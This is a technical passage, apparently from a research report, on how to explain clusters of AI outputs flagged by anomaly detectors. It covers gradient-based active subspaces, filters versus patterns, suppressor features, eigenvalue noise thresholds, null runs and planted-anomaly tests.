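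Romor and colleagues measured success by R², the share of a function's variance that the reduced description predicts. For x₁⁴ − x₂⁴, one global direction gave an R² of 0.78, while three groups with one direction each gave about 0.97. When they allowed the middle group two directions, R² rose to 1. On an eight-input model of Ebola transmission, grouping with the weighted distance improved the result by more than 10 per cent, but ordinary K-means sometimes gave no improvement.

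They also tested cos(|x|²), which depends only on the distance from the centre, like the score of a compact cluster. This function has no preferred direction, and their weighted distance gave no significant gain. Dividing the space did improve predictions, but a set of local directions explains a ball-shaped cluster less well than simply saying that it is a ball.

Dividing a cluster more finely does not always help. Romor and colleagues construct a function that mostly slopes along x₁ but has a narrow strip with a small, rapid ripple along x₂. Analyzing the strip separately gives x₂ as its main direction because the ripple is steep, and the total error can be larger than with one global direction. Smaller groups also leave fewer gradients for each matrix, so Romor and colleagues set a minimum group size. Dividing a cluster of 500 replies into ten groups, for example, would leave only about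 50 gradients per matrix.

### Comparing the cluster with the reference set

Another possible remedy is to compute one gradient matrix over the flagged cluster and another over the reference set, and look for directions along which the score is much steeper in the cluster. No published study appears to have used this to explain a flagged cluster, but the examples above suggest when it would work.

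For a shift of 2 standard deviations with λ = 0.15, the mean squared slope was about 1.6 over the anomalies and 0.11 over the reference set. Suppose the learned score also has a meaningless ripple in another direction, with a mean squared slope of 2 over both sets. The ripple would be the leading direction in the cluster's matrix. But the ratio of the cluster's matrix to the reference matrix would be about 15 along the shift and 1 along the ripple, so ranking directions by this ratio would put the shift first.

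The comparison works here because the detector's slope shrinks where anomalies are rare. If we retrained a classifier to separate only the flagged cluster from the reference set, its ideal logit would have the same slope m everywhere. The ratio would then be 1 along the shift too, and the method would discard the shift direction, even though it is the correct one. The ratio can also be unreliable along directions where the reference slope is close to zero, because a small error there can make it huge. The comparison cannot separate subgroups, because the gradients in the reference set also mix a and b.

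### A bound on what the discarded directions contain

*Certified dimension reduction in nonlinear Bayesian inverse problems* (Zahm, Cui and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound we can apply to how much of the difference between anomalies and normal outputs a subspace could miss. A *prior* distribution describes what we believe about unknown quantities before a measurement, and a *posterior* distribution describes what we believe afterwards. The ratio of posterior to prior density is proportional to the likelihood. The paper does not discuss anomaly detection, but the mathematics carries over directly if we replace the prior with the distribution of normal outputs and the posterior with that of the anomalies. The log-likelihood then becomes log ψ plus a constant.

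Let D be the average of log ψ over the anomalies. This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Now keep r directions and imagine a simplified anomaly distribution. It matches the real anomalies along the kept directions and, given a point's position along those, follows the reference distribution in everything else. D then splits exactly into a part that the simplified distribution preserves and a part that it loses, and

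lost part ≤ (κ/2)(μᵣ₊₁ + … + μ_d).

The μ's are the eigenvalues of the uncentred gradient matrix of log ψ, averaged over the anomalies. The constant κ is 1 if the reference distribution is normal and its coordinates are standardised and uncorrelated. It is larger for distributions that depart from this shape. The proof resembles the earlier one for prediction errors but uses the related logarithmic Sobolev inequality instead of the Poincaré inequality.

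The shift is a good test of the bound. The uncentred matrix has only one non-zero eigenvalue, |m|², so if we keep that direction, the bound is zero and nothing is lost. If we keep no directions, the bound is |m|²/2, which is exactly the divergence between the two distributions. The centred matrix would fail this test because all its eigenvalues are zero, which would imply that we could drop every direction without losing anything.

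The bound also helps in choosing between brevity and formality. Dropping brevity loses 4.5, while dropping formality loses only about 0.4, within its bound of 1.6. Brevity therefore accounts for about 92 per cent of the difference between the flagged replies and the reference set. It ranks first under the cluster average but not under the reference average.

For a compact cluster, the bound is much larger than the true loss. Zahm and colleagues derive the exact loss for normal distributions that differ only in their spread. By their formula, each discarded direction of the compact cluster adds about 1.8 to the loss, while the bound is 49 per direction. When the two spreads are nearly equal, the bound is about twice the true loss. By either measure, no small subspace is enough for the compact cluster, because every direction contributes equally.

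A small loss does not guarantee a good description. For two subgroups shifted 60 degrees apart, keeping only the first eigenvector loses at most about 2 out of a total of roughly 7.3, yet that eigenvector describes neither subgroup correctly. Keeping both eigenvectors reduces the loss to zero, but the bound applies to the plane as a whole and does not justify interpreting either axis by itself.

### The price of averaging over other outputs

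Zahm and colleagues also show that the bound still holds if we average over some other distribution, as long as we multiply it by the largest value of the anomalies' density divided by that distribution's density. With the reference set, this factor is ten billion for the compact cluster in ten dimensions. For a shift it is infinite, so the reference average has no guarantee, even though it happens to find the right direction.

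The inspected set is much safer. A fraction λ of it consists of anomalies, so its density is at least λ times the anomalies' density, and the factor is at most 1/λ. This bound is less than 7 at λ = 0.15 and about 290 at the real Higgs fraction of 0.0035. However, the guarantee requires the gradient of log ψ, so we would first have to divide the detector's gradient by w, which magnifies its errors.

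Cui and Tong (2021), in *A unified performance analysis of likelihood-informed subspace methods*, write that the reference average is easier to estimate, but that the target average (here, the average over anomalies) tends to give a more accurate subspace. They expect the difference to be greatest when the target is concentrated in a small region.

A test by Zahm and colleagues supports this. They compared several ways of choosing the subspace on a 200-dimensional problem, estimating the concentrations of four gases at 50 altitudes from simulated satellite measurements. Averaging the gradients over the posterior gave the best accuracy overall, and an older method that also averages over the posterior did reasonably well. The other methods, including averaging over the prior, were much less accurate for any given number of directions.

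The bound assumes that the reference distribution is reasonably close to a single smooth hump, which may not be true for AI outputs. If the embeddings of normal replies form many separate groups, κ could be so large that the bound is useless. *Prior normalization for certified likelihood-informed subspace detection of Bayesian inverse problems* (2022) solves this by changing the coordinates so that the reference distribution becomes standard normal. But the change is nonlinear, so a flat subspace in the new coordinates may be a curved surface in the original ones, which is harder to interpret.

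The eigenvalues also have to be estimated from a finite sample and a learned score. In the satellite test, eigenvalues from small samples always underestimated the loss, especially when many directions were kept, though 1,000 posterior samples gave a fairly good estimate. Zahm and colleagues could calculate the gradients from a known physical model, whereas a detector has to learn them. *Dimension reduction via score ratio matching* (2024) trains a network to output the gradient of the log density ratio directly, which avoids differentiating an imperfect estimate of the ratio. The method needs a reference density with a known formula, such as a standard normal distribution, but the density of ordinary replies has no known formula.

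## Do the detector's directions show what the flagged outputs share?

In the examples of clusters so far, the coordinates of normal outputs were uncorrelated. In that case, the gradient for a shifted cluster points along the shift, so the detector uses the same direction in which the outputs differ from normal ones. But the coordinates of embeddings and activations are usually correlated, and the two directions can then be very different.

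Let normal outputs follow N(0, Σ), where Σ is their covariance matrix, and let the anomalies follow N(μ, Σ), which is the same cloud of points moved by μ. The logarithm of a normal density with mean m is −½(x − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) plus a constant. When we subtract one logarithm from the other, the quadratic terms cancel and leave

log ψ = μᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½μᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

The gradient is therefore Σ⁻¹μ everywhere, not μ. A detector trained on an inspected set has the gradient wΣ⁻¹μ, so its leading eigenvector also lies along Σ⁻¹μ. More data would only make the estimate of this direction more precise.

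Suppose that the polite assistant's flagged replies are long-winded. Let x₁ be the length of a reply and x₂ the number of points it makes, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Replies that make more points are usually longer, so let the correlation be 0.9. The flagged replies are one standard deviation longer than normal but make the usual number of points, so μ = (1, 0). The matrix Σ⁻¹ has 1/0.19 on its diagonal and −0.9/0.19 elsewhere, which gives

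Σ⁻¹μ = (5.26, −4.74).

The flagged replies are longer on average than the others, but they make the same average number of points. The gradient is proportional to (1, −0.9), so the score rises with x₁ − 0.9x₂, the length of a reply beyond what its number of points would suggest. This excess length separates the groups by 2.3 standard deviations, while length alone separates them by 1. With equal numbers of both kinds of reply, the best classifier would be right 87 per cent of the time using both features and 69 per cent using only length. The detector needs x₂, the number of points, because it predicts how long a reply ought to be. Someone who read the gradient as a description of the flagged replies would wrongly conclude that they make few points.

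The negative weight reflects a real difference among replies of the same length, where the flagged ones make 0.9 standard deviations fewer points on average. *cc-Shapley* (2026) relates this effect to *collider bias*. Length depends both on the number of points and on whatever makes the assistant long-winded. These two causes are unrelated overall but become related among replies of equal length.

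### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, analysed this problem for recordings of brain activity. They call the weights that extract a signal from the data a *filter*, and the signal's strengths across the channels a *pattern*. In their simplest example, one channel records a signal plus a heartbeat and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the filter is (1, −1), but the pattern is (1, 0) because only the first channel contains the signal. Mistaking a filter for a map of some brain function might lead a surgeon to cut in the wrong place.

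The irrelevant channel can get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a channel whose correlation with the correct label is only 0.04 as to the other channel. Including that channel raises the classifier's correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

The gradient of a linear detector is a filter. To convert a filter w into a pattern, we multiply it by the covariance matrix of the data, Σₓ:

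a ∝ Σₓw.

Each entry of Σₓw is the covariance between one coordinate and the weighted sum w · x. In the example of long-winded replies, multiplying (5.26, −4.74) by the covariance matrix of the normal replies gives back (1, 0). For several filters, written as the columns of a matrix W, the full formula is A = ΣₓW(WᵀΣₓW)⁻¹. The last factor only recombines the columns of ΣₓW, so the corrected subspace is the span of ΣₓW.

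The correction assumes that each coordinate is a sum of the extracted signals, weighted by their patterns, plus noise that is uncorrelated with them. It also depends on how well the filter extracts the signal, because if some noise remains in the score, channels that contain only noise will appear in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues therefore suggest using a classifier's accuracy to decide whether its pattern is worth interpreting. This condition is hard for a detector of rare anomalies to meet.

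The detector doesn't have to be linear. Suppose the anomalies have the same average as normal outputs but extra variance along some direction a. The gradient then changes from point to point but always lies along Σ⁻¹a, and multiplying by Σ recovers a.

For a simple shift, however, it is easier to find the pattern without a classifier. Haufe and colleagues show that, for standard linear classifiers, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each coordinate with the label. With a reference set and an inspected set, computing this covariance amounts to subtracting one average from the other. The difference is λμ, which has the right direction however small λ is, although sampling noise may hide it. An active subspace is therefore most useful when the groups differ in a way their averages do not show.

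In simulations with 64 channels, Haufe and colleagues mixed a known signal with a strong distractor and trained three versions of a linear classifier. Their filters had correlations of only 0.44 to 0.76 with the true pattern, and all had large weights in an area with no signal. After the correction, the correlations rose to between 0.96 and 0.99, about as high as for the simple covariance with the label.

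*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) shows that the gap can be even wider in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied activations, one at a time, from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They then trained linear probes to predict from the activations alone which copies would produce the correct answer. Across 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the pattern was almost the same vector as the difference between the average activations of successful and unsuccessful copies, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees.

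The gradient matrix of a linear probe only recovers the probe's weights, so an active subspace analysis of these probes would have given directions more than 70 degrees away from the actual difference between the groups. Unlike an anomaly detector, these probes had correct labels, so the difficulty of finding rare anomalies does not explain the gap.

### Suppressor features

The number of points is what statisticians call a *suppressor*. It carries no information about the group by itself, but it helps a classifier remove irrelevant variation from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good classifier would use age to adjust the blood pressure reading.

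*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in experiments with artificial data that suppressors cause problems for many popular methods of explaining classifiers. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) then derived exact formulas for a two-feature problem much like that of the long-winded replies. The gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP (all standard measures of feature importance) assign importance to the suppressor whenever the two features are correlated, while the pattern assigns it none.

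Shuffling one feature at a time, as the CMS physicists did, has the same problem. They then compared the inputs' values in high-scoring events with those in all events, which helps guard against it because a pure suppressor would have much the same values in both.

The Higgs study concludes from the average gradient alone that the detected events have weaker jets. But the gradient could instead arise because the detector uses jet momentum to judge how much momentum the tau products should have, just as the number of points indicates how long a reply should be. Comparing the average jet momentum in the two sets would be a simple check.

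One possible remedy is to *whiten* the data before training, replacing the coordinates with new ones that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. In whitened coordinates, the gradient for a shifted cluster points along the shift. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested five such transformations (one of which only approximates whitening) with 16 explanation methods. The classifiers had to tell two shapes apart in small images with correlated background noise. Three of the transformations made the explanations nearly as accurate, on average, as with uncorrelated noise, but the benefit varied widely between explanation methods and types of classifier.

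Whitening may not be enough, and the long-winded replies show one reason. If we whiten them with the inverse square root of Σ, a standard choice, the gradient becomes (1.94, −1.22). The second coordinate still has 63 per cent as much weight as the first, compared with 90 per cent before. That weight is correct for the whitened data because the new second coordinate contains some of the old first one, so anyone who still calls the new coordinate "number of points" will make the same mistake as before.

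Suppressors can also dominate the active subspace of a nonlinear detector. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The three inputs are

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d,

and the group depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The score (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) equals s₁s₂ and classifies every case correctly. Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). If the signals are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared slopes along the three inputs are 1, 1 and 2. The suppressor x₃ therefore ranks first, although it contains nothing but the disturbance.

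The gradient matrix has eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0, and its first eigenvector is proportional to (1, −1, −2). Multiplying by the covariance matrix of the inputs turns this eigenvector into (1, −1, 0) and leaves the second, (1, 1, 0), unchanged. The corrected subspace is therefore the plane of x₁ and x₂, which is the right answer. Comparing averages would find nothing, because every input has the same average in both groups. Comparing the full distribution of each input separately wouldn't help either, because the groups differ only in how the inputs combine.

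One covariance matrix is enough in this example because the disturbance affects the inputs in the same way everywhere. When correlations differ from place to place, Gjølbye and colleagues apply the correction locally. Their method, PatternLocal, approximates the classifier near a chosen point with a linear function, then fits each input to that function's values on nearby data. Fitting to the true labels would explain the task instead of the classifier. PatternLocal consistently outperformed the other methods on a benchmark with suppressors, but it needs enough data near each point. In a 384-dimensional embedding, close neighbours would be too scarce, as they were for the local linear fits described earlier.

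A large weight on an irrelevant feature can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Feature salience* (2026) discusses image classifiers that appear to rely on a watermark. Such a classifier may only be subtracting the watermark from the pixels underneath, rather than using it to recognise one group. The names in the Alice and Bob experiments, by contrast, were a real shortcut. The gradient can be large in both cases, but comparing how often the feature occurs in each group would distinguish them.

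### Equally accurate detectors with different directions

Suppressors are irrelevant features that get too much weight. A detector can also ignore features that the flagged outputs share, if other features provide the same information.

Suppose x₁ is the number of words in a reply and x₂ is the number of characters. Let both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and let the flagged replies be higher than normal by the same amount on both. A detector that uses only x₁ is as accurate as one that uses only x₂, and the best detector, which uses their sum, separates the groups 0.25 per cent better than either. Yet the first two detectors have gradients along (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their active subspaces are at right angles.

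The covariance correction nearly removes this disagreement by turning the two directions into (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), which are less than one degree apart. The corrected directions also show that the flagged replies are high on both counts, which neither gradient does. The correction restores x₂ to the first description only because x₂ is correlated with x₁. If the detector ignored another feature that the flagged replies shared, and that feature was uncorrelated with length among normal replies, multiplying by the normal replies' covariance matrix would not restore it.

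Which redundant features a detector uses can depend on its type, its starting point or the sample. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that many solutions to a training task can perform equally well while relying on different concepts. The results of Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest how much the sample matters. They trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between the weights was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, or about 34 degrees. It was 0.99 for both the patterns and the differences between averages.

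Similar scores are weak evidence that detectors use the same directions. In the study of quirky models, several detectors gave very similar results across tasks, but their gradients could still have differed.

### Gradients that leave the data

A gradient depends on how the detector's score changes in every direction, including those in which no real output lies. In the long-winded example, the data have a standard deviation of 1.38 along the direction (1, 1), where length and number of points rise together, but only 0.32 along the gradient. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks components along directions in which normal outputs vary a lot and magnifies those along directions in which they hardly vary. Moving along the gradient therefore soon leads to combinations of features that are rare or impossible.

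The problem is worst when the data do not vary at all in some direction. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are equal for every real output, and consider the scores

f = x₁ + k(x₁ − x₂).

The second term is zero for all real outputs, so k doesn't affect their scores or the detector's accuracy. But the gradient is (1 + k, −k). With k = 100, it lies within 0.3 degrees of (1, −1), a direction in which real outputs never differ. The gradient matrix would then almost entirely describe how the detector scores impossible points, even if we averaged it only over real ones. Training doesn't favor any value of k unless it penalizes large weights.

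Here the covariance correction removes the problem completely, because it turns the gradient into (1, 1) for every k. It works less well when the data lie on a curved surface. If the points are spread evenly around a circle, their covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity, so multiplying by it leaves every direction unchanged. The slope towards or away from the centre is still arbitrary, and only a local covariance matrix could remove that slope.

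This problem is more serious for text because text is discrete. An embedding network assigns a point to every text, but most points in the representation space need not correspond to any text. If we add a multiple of the gradient to the embedding of a flagged reply, the new point may not correspond to any reply we could read. Wilming and colleagues describe a related problem with *counterfactual explanations*, which give the smallest change that would alter a classifier's decision. In their two-feature problem, the smallest change always involves the suppressor when the features are correlated. Someone who followed such an explanation to change a long-winded reply would both shorten it and add points to its content, although the number of points it made was never unusual.

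Comparing real outputs at different positions along a direction is safer, because every example is at least possible. But outputs that differ along a filter also differ in everything correlated with it, so the comparison reveals more about the pattern than about the filter.

### What a filter is good for

Despite these problems, a filter correctly shows what made the detector flag the outputs, which is the second of the three questions. If we added points to a long-winded reply without making it longer, its score would fall. The filter predicts this, while the pattern, (1, 0), suggests that the number of points is irrelevant.

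An active subspace also leaves out directions that the detector ignores, and *Operator Surrogates* (2026) gives this as the method's advantage over PCA. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) similarly choose subspaces of a network's activations for their relevance to the network's prediction instead of their variance.

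Even so, it is not entirely clear what it means for a detector to "use" a feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* raises this doubt with a classifier that subtracts a suppressor so completely that its output no longer depends on the suppressor in real data. The same thing happens in the example of the long-winded replies. The detector uses the number of points in the sense that changing it alone would change the score. But among normal replies, the score is uncorrelated with the number of points, because replies with more points are usually longer, and the effect of the extra length cancels the effect of the extra points.

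Finding what distinguishes the flagged outputs from normal ones requires the pattern or a direct comparison of the two groups. Neither the filter nor the pattern shows what in the model produced the outputs, because both come from existing outputs.

The filter and the pattern are most informative together. The pattern shows that the flagged replies are longer than usual, and the filter shows that the detector measures length relative to the number of points. These findings suggest describing the replies as "long-winded", which fits them better than "long". The description "long with few points" is not true of the replies as a group.

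## How can a real direction be told from noise?

Suppose a detector flags 40 outputs in a space of 384 dimensions. Each output's gradient adds at most one new direction to the gradient matrix, so at least 344 of the matrix's eigenvalues are exactly zero. A plot of the eigenvalues therefore falls steeply whether or not the outputs have anything in common.

It would do so even if the 40 gradients were pure noise, with independent components of variance 1. With unlimited data, every eigenvalue would then be 1. With 40 gradients, a formula in *PCA in High Dimensions* (Johnstone and Paul, 2018) puts the non-zero eigenvalues between about 4.4 and 16.8. They decline gradually to the fortieth and then drop to zero. Keeping the directions before the largest gap would therefore mean keeping 40, which is just the sample size.

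### How many gradients are enough

Even if we knew the function f perfectly, averaging over a finite number of points would introduce an error. Constantine and Gleich show that the number of gradients needed to guarantee a given relative accuracy for an eigenvalue grows only logarithmically with the number of dimensions, but with the square of the ratio between the first eigenvalue and the one being estimated. An eigenvalue a tenth as large as the first may therefore need a hundred times as many gradients as the first.

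The error in the estimated directions also depends on the gaps between eigenvalues. If the true gradient matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.9, and sampling error adds 0.05 to both off-diagonal entries, the first eigenvector turns by 22.5 degrees. With eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, the same error would turn it by only about 3 degrees.

To compare subspaces with several dimensions, we need *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the subspaces have the same dimension, the largest principal angle is zero only when they coincide. Two planes that share one line but are otherwise perpendicular have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees.

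*A Probabilistic Subspace Bound with Application to Active Subspaces* (Holodnak, Ipsen and Smith, 2018) gives a formula for how many gradients are enough to keep the largest principal angle below a chosen limit. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. If the second eigenvalue is half the first, the eigenvalues sum to twice the first, and no gradient has a squared length more than four times the first eigenvalue, about 14,000 gradients are enough to be 95 per cent sure that the angle is below 30 degrees. If the second eigenvalue is instead 90 per cent of the first, the formula gives about 350,000.

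These guarantees are very conservative. In a test with ten variables, Constantine and Gleich used only 28 gradients and still got good estimates of the subspaces above large eigenvalue gaps.

But so far we have taken the detector as given, even though it is learned from a finite sample. We could compute a neural network detector's gradient at a million points and know its active subspace almost exactly, including any directions that come from chance bumps in its score. Computing more gradients can't correct this error, so we would need more training data or a better detector.

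### The threshold for weak directions

A simple model shows when noise completely hides a real direction. Suppose each gradient is random noise with a mean squared slope of 1 in every direction except one real direction, where it has a larger value, ℓ. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the noise will line up by chance along some direction, and the first eigenvector will follow that direction unless the real one is stronger.

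With d dimensions and n gradients, the real direction has to exceed

ℓ = 1 + √(d/n).

Above this threshold, the angle θ between the first eigenvector and the real direction is given approximately by

cos²θ = (1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²)/(1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)), where γ = d/n.

Below it, Johnstone and Paul write, the eigenvector gives no information about the real direction. The table applies these formulas to 384 dimensions.

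| Gradients | Threshold for ℓ | Error if ℓ = 1.5 | Error if ℓ = 3 | Error if ℓ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.10 | No information | No information | 70° |
| 200 | 2.39 | No information | 59° | 40° |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | No information | 29° | 19° |
| 5,000 | 1.28 | 39° | 14° | 9° |

With 40 gradients, even a real direction whose squared slope is five times that of the noise is barely recoverable. It is also hard to notice, because the first eigenvalue would be about 17.0 with the direction and 16.8 without it, a difference smaller than the usual variation between samples.

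The formulas describe the limit in which n and d are both large. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) explains that a fixed sample has no sharp threshold, and the probability of losing the direction grows gradually instead. *Sparse PCA* (2024) notes that if the direction is equally likely to point anywhere, no method can usefully estimate it below the threshold. Some methods can do better if the direction involves only a few coordinates, but we have no particular reason to expect that of a text embedding.

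The table is probably optimistic for a real detector, because it is based on gradients with independent errors. Neighbouring points lie on the same random bumps in the detector's output, so their errors are correlated, and a thousand gradients may contain much less information than a thousand with independent errors would.

### Why selection exaggerates the result

If 1,000 reference outputs and 1,000 inspected outputs come from the same distribution, with 384 independent coordinates of variance 1, their averages will still differ slightly in every coordinate. These differences form a vector about 0.88 long, since its expected squared length is 384 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 0.768.

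A detector that scores outputs along this vector will separate the two sets by 0.88 standard deviations. A randomly chosen inspected output will score higher than a randomly chosen reference output about 73 per cent of the time. On new outputs, the figure falls to 50 per cent, because there is no real difference between inspected and reference outputs.

Selecting a cluster by its score also exaggerates how unusual it looks. If we flag the 40 highest-scoring inspected outputs, they will lie more than 2 standard deviations from the average along the detector's direction. They will also look unusual in anything correlated with the score, such as length. This would happen on new data too, because we selected the outputs for being extreme. We can test whether the direction is real by checking whether more inspected outputs than reference outputs pass the same threshold. In this example, about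 equal numbers would pass on new data.

Neuroscientists have made similar mistakes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites research showing that correlations between brain activity and behaviour came out spuriously large when researchers used the same data to choose brain regions and to measure them. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested.

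The simplest protection is to divide both sets at random into four parts:

1. Train the detector on one part.
2. Use another to set the threshold for flagging and any other settings, such as the size of the neighbourhoods for local linear fits.
3. Apply the threshold to a third part, and compute the gradient matrix from the outputs that pass.
4. Keep the last part for testing the directions and any description based on them.

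Splitting the inspected replies into quarters leaves little to analyse in each when anomalies are rare. If 5 per cent of 10,000 replies are anomalous, each quarter contains only about 125 anomalies. Researchers can recover some of the loss by rotating the quarters and repeating the analysis, but the results will no longer be independent.

### Null runs

The Dante and Higgs experiments tested for an anomaly with *null runs*, which repeat the whole procedure on new samples of normal outputs or on the original sets with shuffled labels. Null runs can also show how large an eigenvalue or how convincing a cluster can arise by chance alone.

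Each null run has to repeat every choice made in the real analysis. If the real analysis examined the 40 highest-scoring outputs, each null run should also examine the 40 highest-scoring outputs. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) calls this a "selection-matched" null and uses the same shortlist sizes and thresholds in the real and null runs.

The first eigenvalue is the largest mean squared slope over all directions, so we should compare it with the first eigenvalues from the null runs, not with the slope along a typical random direction. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies this principle to the search for the feature whose average activation differs most between two groups of texts. With the real labels, the largest difference was 31.55. In 200 runs with shuffled labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55.

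If b out of B null runs match or exceed the real result, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(B + 1).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that this is valid for any number of runs, but the number limits how small p can be. The smallest possible value is 0.048 with 20 runs and 0.0099 with 100.

The choice of normal sets determines what a null run can rule out. Suppose a company compares this month's replies with last month's. For a null run, it could split last month's replies in two at random, which would show the effect of chance alone. It could instead compare two earlier months, which would also show the effect of ordinary changes from month to month. A direction that stands out against the random split but not against the earlier months is real, but may only reflect the usual changes in what customers ask.

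According to Amram and colleagues, the ATLAS particle physics experiment trained a generative model on a small random fraction of its data, to dilute any rare signal, and used it to produce many artificial samples without anomalies. Running the anomaly search on these samples revealed a significant bias that other checks had not made fully apparent. However, an artificial sample can be too easy a test, especially if the anomaly detector relies on a similar generative model.

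For a detector that works on activations, we can also replace the model with a copy that has random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did this with BERT, an early language model from Google. Linear probes on each layer's activations did much better than chance at predicting whether film reviews were positive, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Random layers can preserve much of the information in their input, so a direction in a model's activations may reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned to compute.

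Scoring above a null run also doesn't show that the model uses the direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a direction whose probe scored 0.632, well above the level expected from shuffled labels. Removing that direction from the model's activations did not change its behaviour, and neither did removing another direction whose probe scored 0.710.

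### Retraining and stability

A direction that changes completely with a new sample is not worth describing. The bootstrap can measure how much a direction varies between samples, but the version that Constantine and Gleich recommend resamples only the gradients already computed, so it misses errors that all the gradients share. In one of their tests, inaccurate gradients created a large gap between eigenvalues where none existed, and the bootstrap gave badly biased estimates of the error in the subspace.

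If the detector is learned, we should retrain it in each bootstrap repetition, as the Higgs study did. A bootstrap sample contains some outputs more than once, so all copies of an output must stay in the same part of the data, either the part used for training or the part used for the explanation. We then compute the largest principal angle between each new subspace and the original one.

The angles need a baseline. Two random directions in 384 dimensions are typically about 87 degrees apart, so even 60 degrees is much closer than chance. But a bootstrap sample contains about 63 per cent of the original outputs, so the retrained detectors will reproduce some of the same chance patterns, and their subspaces may agree fairly well even when there is no real direction. Repeating the bootstrap within a few null runs shows how much agreement to expect from this overlap. Another option is to train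 two detectors on separate halves of the data.

### Reproducing the score on new outputs

If r directions summarise the detector, an output's r coordinates along them should be enough to predict its score. To test this, we can fit a flexible function from these coordinates to the score and measure R² on outputs not used in the analysis. We should also measure R² separately among high-scoring outputs, because normal outputs may dominate the overall figure.

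A high R² shows that the summary closely matches the detector, but the detector may still be wrong. For example, the score of the detector trained on two identical distributions depends on a single direction, which reproduces the score perfectly on new outputs but is pure noise. We should therefore also train a small classifier on the r coordinates alone and test whether it can tell new inspected outputs from new reference outputs.

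We can run the same tests on other directions for comparison. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares each steering direction with three kinds of alternative. The first kind is completely random, and the second consists of random combinations of the eight directions along which activations vary most. The steering direction is the average of the differences between paired examples, and the third kind is the same average with the sign of each difference flipped at random. Completely random directions are the easiest to beat because they don't reflect the structure of the activations. The averages with random signs preserve much more of that structure, but may still point partly along the original direction.

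### A test with a planted anomaly

The description could still be wrong even if all these checks pass. The best way to test it is to plant an anomaly whose common property is known. The quirky models could be used for this, but ordinary replies allow more control.

Suppose we take 20,000 normal replies from an assistant and divide them at random into a reference set and an inspected set. We then ask a language model to rewrite 5 per cent of the inspected replies so that they end with a question. The same model should rewrite all the other replies without adding a question. Otherwise, the detector might find the model's style instead of the planted property.

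For each altered reply, we also make a version without the question. The average difference between the embeddings of the two versions gives the true direction of the shift. We can compare that direction with the detector's direction after the covariance correction. The uncorrected direction is a filter, so we should compare it with the gradient of a classifier trained on the true labels. That classifier also shows roughly how well any detector could do with the same data.

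The criteria for success should be fixed in advance. A reasonable standard might be:

- When nothing is planted, the procedure reports a direction in no more than 5 per cent of repetitions.
- When 5 per cent of the inspected replies are altered, it reports a direction in at least 90 per cent of repetitions, and the corrected direction is usually within 45 degrees of the true one. At 45 degrees, it captures about 71 per cent of the length of the shift.
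- People who don't know the planted property can identify it from new replies chosen using the direction, and do so much more often than with directions from null runs.

The test should also include an anomaly that a comparison of averages would miss, such as one in which half of the altered replies are much more formal and half are much more casual. If the active subspace also misses it, there is little reason to use the method.

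Repeating the test with smaller values of λ would show where the method stops working. Amram and colleagues recommend varying the strength of planted signals in this way, within a realistic range. They also suggest that an outside party choose some of the signals and keep them hidden until the method is final, since researchers may otherwise tune it to the examples they know.

A range of properties is necessary because performance on one is a poor predictor of performance on another. The CMS experiment tested its anomaly detectors on about 20 kinds of simulated signal. For some signals, the detectors improved the significance by up to a factor of six over a search without anomaly detection, but for several of the harder ones, no detector helped.

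## How are a language model's own sensitive directions found?

We can take gradients of a language model's output with respect to its token embeddings, or the activations at any later layer. An embedding is the list of numbers the model first turns a token into, and everything the model computes from these numbers is smooth. The output has no gradient with respect to the text itself, because text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts.

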